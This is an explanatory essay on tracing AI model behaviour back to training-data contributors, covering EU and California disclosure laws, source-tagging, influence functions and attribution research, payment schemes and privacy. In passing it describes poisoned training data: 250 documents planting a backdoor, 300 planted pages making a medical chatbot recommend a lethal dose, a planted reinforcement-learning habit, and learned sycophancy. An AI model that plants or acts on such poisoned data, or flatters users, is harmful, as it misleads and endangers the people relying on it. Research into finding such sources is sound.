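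Provenance records list who supplied each text in the training data, but it takes attribution to find out which of those texts influenced the model's behavior. Both are needed to trace a behavior to particular contributors, since attribution alone leads to a text whose origin nobody knows. The developer has to keep the records from the start, because a trained model's parameters contain no links back to the data.

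### What developers must disclose

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning and also applies to free, open-source models. A developer must name the large public datasets it used and list the 10 percent of scraped web domains that supplied the most content. Small companies can list fewer. The developer must also describe any data it collected from its users and any text it generated with other AI models. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

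The EU summary does not have to identify individual works or the exact mix of sources, and developers give the amount of text only within very broad ranges, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. But responsibility depends heavily on the mix and on when developers used each source. A reader could not tell, for example, whether a developer had used documents about misbehaving AIs at a stage where they help or at one where they do harm.

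Developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the duty until August 2026, and models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027. When enforcement started, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in lawsuits. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

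In California, *Civil Code section 3111* has required a similar summary since January 2026, with twelve items that include the datasets' sources or owners, whether they contain personal information, when the developer collected and first used them, and whether and why the developer cleaned them. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop the law. Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to block it because xAI had not shown it was likely to prove that the law violated its free-speech rights. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, has filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about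 AI systems.

Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's model Grok trained on one of their drawings. The California summary might name a dataset and the period of collection, but it doesn't have to include a searchable list of works. Someone harmed by a model may find the summary's item on data cleaning more useful than any list of names. If a developer discloses that it used twenty years of posts from a medical forum and did nothing to remove outdated advice, the injured person's lawyer can start by investigating that failure.

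### A model that names its sources

Developers can also build source labels into the model itself. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *DEBUGLM*. They gave each dataset its own tag and trained the model on two versions of every example. One was the ordinary request and answer. The other had a debugging signal before the request and the dataset's tag after the answer. Training minimized

L = L_std + β · L_debug

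where L_std measures the model's errors on the ordinary versions, L_debug measures its errors on the tagged versions, and β sets how much the tagged versions count. Ordinary users of the finished model see no tags. A developer who adds the debugging signal gets an answer followed by the name of a dataset.

Mo and colleagues trained two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on five datasets that ranged from medical conversations to questions about dangerous knowledge. On new questions from the same datasets, the models named the right dataset about 96 percent of the time on average. The developer could also switch off a dataset, and the model would then refuse nearly all questions related to it but still answer the others.

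These datasets were fairly easy to tell apart, since a small separate program trained to guess the dataset did slightly better. However, the separate methods failed when Mo and colleagues made the questions multiple choice, with a single letter as the answer, while the tags remained accurate. Even a correct tag does not show that the dataset caused the answer, because the model may well have learned the same fact elsewhere. The researchers checked each tag against the test question's source dataset, but they did not retrain the model without that dataset to see whether the answer changed.

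The tags also identify datasets rather than people. Mo and colleagues rejected tagging every example because it would take too many resources and fit poorly with how models learn, since complex behavior usually comes from the overall character of a dataset. A tag meaning "ratings from the third firm" could help a developer catch a careless supplier, but a court couldn't work out which author to blame from a tag meaning "the public web".

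### How influence functions work

Attribution methods are meant to measure the effect of single examples. Most start from the leave-one-out question of how the model would behave if we removed one example and trained it again. The direct way to answer it is to retrain the model once for each example. At the $35,000 that Tice and colleagues paid for each version of their model, testing the roughly 46 million documents they had filtered out would cost about $1.6 trillion.

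*Influence functions* estimate the answer without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′, θ*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- z is the training example under investigation, and z′ is the piece of model output we want to explain.
- θ* is the list of the model's settings at the end of training.
- L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. A text that surprises the model has a high loss.
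- ∇L is the gradient, a list showing how fast the loss would change if we adjusted each setting slightly.
- H is the Hessian, a table showing how the slopes of the average training loss change as the settings change. In other words, it describes how curved the loss is around θ*. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- The raised T means that we multiply the lists on either side entry by entry and add up the products.

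Read from right to left, the formula starts with the gradient for z, which measures how that example pulls on the model's settings. H⁻¹ converts the pull into a shift in the settings, which is small where the loss curves steeply. The gradient for z′ converts the shift into a change in how well the model predicts the output. Dividing this by the number of training examples, n, gives an estimate of how much the loss on z′ would rise if we left out z.

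Suppose a model has a single setting, predicts the same number every time, and has a loss of half the squared error. It was trained on 100 numbers that average 50, so it predicts 50. One of the training numbers is 70, and we want to know how much that number helps the model predict 60. The gradient is 50 − 70 = −20 for the training number and 50 − 60 = −10 for the test number, and H is 1. The formula gives 200, and dividing by 100 gives an estimated rise of 2 in the loss on 60 if the 70 is deleted. If we delete the 70 and average the other 99 numbers, the model predicts about 49.8 and its loss on 60 rises by 2.04, very close to the estimate.

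It is good because the loss in this example is bowl-shaped and training has reached the bottom. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Their loss may be flat in some directions, in which case H has no inverse, or curve downward in others, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Researchers can adjust H to make the calculation possible, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that the result then no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect. For a model with 6.9 billion settings, H would also have about 48 billion billion entries, so researchers replace it with much simpler approximations.

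The leave-one-out effect is an imperfect measure of an example's influence, even when someone measures it by retraining. Training involves randomness, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. That difference can easily exceed the effect of one web page. Removing one example at a time also fails to reveal effects that examples have only as a group.

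### Do the estimates find the right examples?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three versions of influence functions on small models, where they knew much more than usual about which text had taught the model what. They picked a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact linking two names, and trained one model on all the text and another on the same text without the sentences that had the property. When only the first model learned the construction or fact, the removed sentences had evidently taught it, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences near the top.

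On average, the methods ranked sentences with the property higher than others, but the results varied widely. For constructions like "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction. The figure was at most 35 percent for facts and at most 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself", which an ordinary keyword search found every time.

Most of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it may help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself". For facts, the top sentences were often less closely related. In one test, 66 percent of them mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and 19 percent mentioned both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." It would be odd to hold the writer of that fragment responsible for a model's output about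 Argentina.

Removing the obvious sources also often failed to remove the knowledge. A model trained on Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the facts in the test. When the researchers removed the sentences that paired the two names in each fact and retrained the model, it still got about 400 of them right. The filter may have missed some pairings, and the model may have inferred or guessed other answers. But if a model can learn a fact without the sentences that state it, the people who wrote those sentences were not necessary for the result, even as a group.

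Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and their models were all much smaller than commercial ones. They warn that mistaken attributions could lead to "unfair compensation" or "unwarranted blame".

Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 of them on seven models and five tasks. Methods that relied on the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared wording, agreed moderately about which examples mattered, but those that relied on different kinds agreed little. If courts divided damages according to attribution scores, what each contributor owed would depend on the method the court chose.

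The best evidence for attribution comes from cases where the harmful data is concentrated. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as insecure computer code or dangerous medical advice. Such training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers looked for the examples that most strengthened an internal pattern associated with a trait such as "evil", rather than those that made one particular answer more likely. When they removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained, the trait became much weaker in every case. A developer with a contaminated fine-tuning set could use this method. But half of each dataset was bad in these experiments, whereas OLMo 3's sycophancy came from so many pairs that Blank and colleagues could not filter it out.

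### A planted habit

Reinforcement learning is harder to trace because the model writes the answers it learns from. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a habit during such training to test whether attribution could find its source. A small model was learning to produce the nonsense word "QZXBT" when it saw another, "frobnitz". Early in training, some answers containing "QZXBT" earned a bonus, and Nautiyal knew which ones. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing answers that had earned the bonus and retraining weakened the habit, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

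The attribution methods picked out the responsible answers more than four times as often as chance would, but mostly by detecting when the model was learning something. Nautiyal also ranked the training steps by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the habit. This control matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs. Within the period when the model was learning, none of the methods did meaningfully better than chance at finding the answers that had taught the habit.

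A finer analysis, which scored each answer separately, gave results that changed from run to run under identical settings. The results could even reverse when the same saved model wrote a new batch of answers, so an expert witness who analyzed only one run could have been confident in a wrong conclusion. The habit also varied, appearing in 100, 40 and 70 percent of test responses in the three runs.

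Nautiyal tested one model with 1.5 billion parameters and one artificial habit, so other settings may give better results. One measure that used only the gradient for the nonsense word, instead of the whole answer, did work in all three runs. This is promising for behavior with a telltale word, but it may help less with flattery, which can take many forms.

### Evidence for an audit, not a verdict

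Other researchers look for the document that best supports a model's answer, without trying to measure the document's effect. For *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) wrote 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented subjects with the help of AI models, trained nine language models on the articles and asked questions about their contents. Their best method placed a correct source among its top ten candidates 77 percent of the time for plainly worded questions, but only 18 percent of the time for indirect ones.

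Li and colleagues present the method as an aid for human auditors and explicitly say it is not a system for "assigning legal or causal responsibility". They are right to limit it this way, because a document that supports an answer may not be the reason the model gave it, and a list of ten candidates that usually includes the source also includes at least several other documents.

A contributor who wants to challenge a developer's figures would also, in practice, have to rely on information from the developer, which has an interest in blaming someone else. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how an outsider without access to a model could train a substitute on the same data and analyze that instead. This worked reasonably well when the substitute had the same general architecture as the original, but failed when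 the outsider did not know the architecture, even if they could send the original model questions. All of these tests assumed that the outsider had the complete training data, which neither the EU nor California requires developers to publish.

### If tracing were perfect

Suppose all these technical problems were solved, and we could use a tool to calculate exactly how the model would have behaved if any given set of contributions had been left out.

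Suppose also that a medical chatbot has recommended a lethal dose of a painkiller, and the tool shows that it would not have done so without 300 pages in its training data. According to the developer's provenance records, all 300 appeared in the same week on newly registered websites. Investigators can look for whoever registered the websites, and the developer knows which pages to delete before it trains the next model. Perfect tracing would be very valuable for concentrated or malicious sources like these.

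Even here, someone has to choose the right pages to test with the tool. If 250 of the 300 were enough to cause the fault, each page would have a leave-one-out effect of zero, and the fault would disappear only when we removed at least 51 of them together. Investigators can't try every group among billions of pages, so they need a reason to suspect that certain pages belong together, such as similar dates, addresses or wording. The provenance records are likely to provide that reason.

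Tracing could also show what the developer might have known. For example, its own filter may have flagged the pages and an employee may have overridden the warning to meet a deadline, or it may have bought the pages from a broker after another customer complained. In a negligence case, such facts would help show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Better tracing would also change what counts as reasonable care, because a developer that could have checked its data at little expense has no good excuse for not checking. Better tracing could therefore leave developers with more responsibility, even though people might expect it to shift responsibility toward contributors.

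The tool would be much less useful for diffuse behavior. If we ran it on each of the 46 million documents that Tice and colleagues removed, most of the numbers it returned would be extremely close to zero. Some would probably be negative, because those documents made the model behave better, and many might change sign if the developer used the same documents at a different stage.

The tool also would not show who was at fault. Suppose two pages contributed equally to the lethal recommendation. A saboteur wrote one last year. The other is a nurse's accurate description of a dose that was standard in 1985, before doctors recognized the danger. The tool would give both pages the same number. We blame the saboteur and not the nurse because of what each knew and intended, which we cannot learn from any experiment on the model.

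### Would exact shares at least allow fair payment?

A defender of tracing could reply that payment does not have to depend on blame. The law already makes some people pay for harm they caused even though they were careful, so if we knew exactly how much each contributor had added, we could charge them accordingly.

But even if we knew every effect, we would still have to choose a rule for dividing the bill among the 300 pages, such as the Shapley value, and decide who counts as one participant. The tool can supply the numbers, but we can't use it to determine which rule is fair. A consistent scheme would also have to pay the authors whose writing had reduced the harm, and most of the amounts owed would still be too small to be worth collecting.

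The argument is stronger when the money goes the other way, from developers to contributors. Jaron Lanier, one of the researchers behind *DataDignity*, has long argued that people should be paid for the data they supply. Hohensinner and colleagues mention FineWeb, a web collection of up to 15 trillion tokens. If documents averaged a thousand tokens each, that would be 15 billion documents. If developers paid $1 billion a year, divided equally, each document would earn just under 7 cents. Someone with 300 blog posts would receive $20 a year, and a publisher with 2 million articles would receive about $133,000. An organization could collect the money on behalf of individuals, as some already do for songwriters.

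An equal division requires only provenance records. Knowing each source's exact effect might make the division fairer, since a good chemistry textbook probably improves a model more than a page of advertising. But if ten newspapers report the same election result, a scheme that paid for leave-one-out effects would pay all ten nothing for it, because the model could still learn the result from the other nine. Paying for influence would also encourage people to write whatever influences models most. The 250 documents that can create a backdoor have far more influence than 250 ordinary pages, so the scheme's designers would first have to decide which kinds of influence deserve a reward.

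Contributors can be paid without measuring how much each of them affected the model. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors came to about $3,000 per book, regardless of each book's effect on the company's models. Those terms required a list of books and their owners. Authors need the same information if their claim rests on the developer having used their work, which seems a reasonable basis.

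Exact shares would be most useful between a developer and a few large suppliers. They could agree in advance on how to measure a supplier's effect, then sign a contract under which the developer pays a bonus for data that improves the model and the supplier gives a refund for data that introduces a bias. Each share would be large enough to be worth calculating, and every party would have accepted the rule before knowing whether it would gain or lose from it.

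### What tracking would cost contributors

Billing or paying a forum user requires knowing who the user is. The loss of anonymity would be serious for people who write about an addiction, an abusive employer or life under a hostile government. A register that connects billions of texts to real names would also attract hackers, police and employers, whatever its original purpose.

Raters would face a similar danger. A rater who compares answers about abortion or religion reveals something about their own beliefs, and a few thousand comparisons may reveal a great deal. If a rating firm stored every judgment under the rater's name, a manager could use the file to find careless workers and also those with unwelcome opinions.

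Some tracking protects privacy. The European Commission expects the public summaries to help people exercise their data-protection rights, for instance by showing which websites a developer scraped. Records of individual files would also help a developer honor a request to delete someone's data before training the next model. Deleting it before training matters because, as Hohensinner and colleagues note, there is still no general way to erase a person's data from a model that has already learned from it. But Sindlinger and colleagues warn that someone who uses attribution to find which data supports a behavior could request its removal to cause harm.

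If tracking came with liability, it could also discourage people from publishing. Suppose one author in 10,000 gets sued over what a model learned, and defending the case costs $20,000. The expected cost is only $2 per author, but most people earn nothing from what they post, so they may stop even if the risk is small. We can only guess how many would. People who write under their own names and have something to lose, such as doctors who explain treatments or researchers who report a model's failures, would have the most reason to stop. Spammers and saboteurs would carry on under false names, so the text available for training would get worse.

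A developer can avoid most of these drawbacks by tracking sources instead of people. For each file, it could record the web address, the date of collection, the license, what its filters found, and when and how often it used the file in training. The rating firm could store judgments under code numbers and reveal a rater's identity only if a court found evidence of deliberate wrongdoing. These records would be enough to remove a contaminated batch and to show what the developer knew. If the records led to 300 planted pages, a court could order the web host to identify whoever paid for the sites, and nobody would need to know who wrote the other billions of pages. Courts already issue similar orders to identify anonymous posters in defamation cases.
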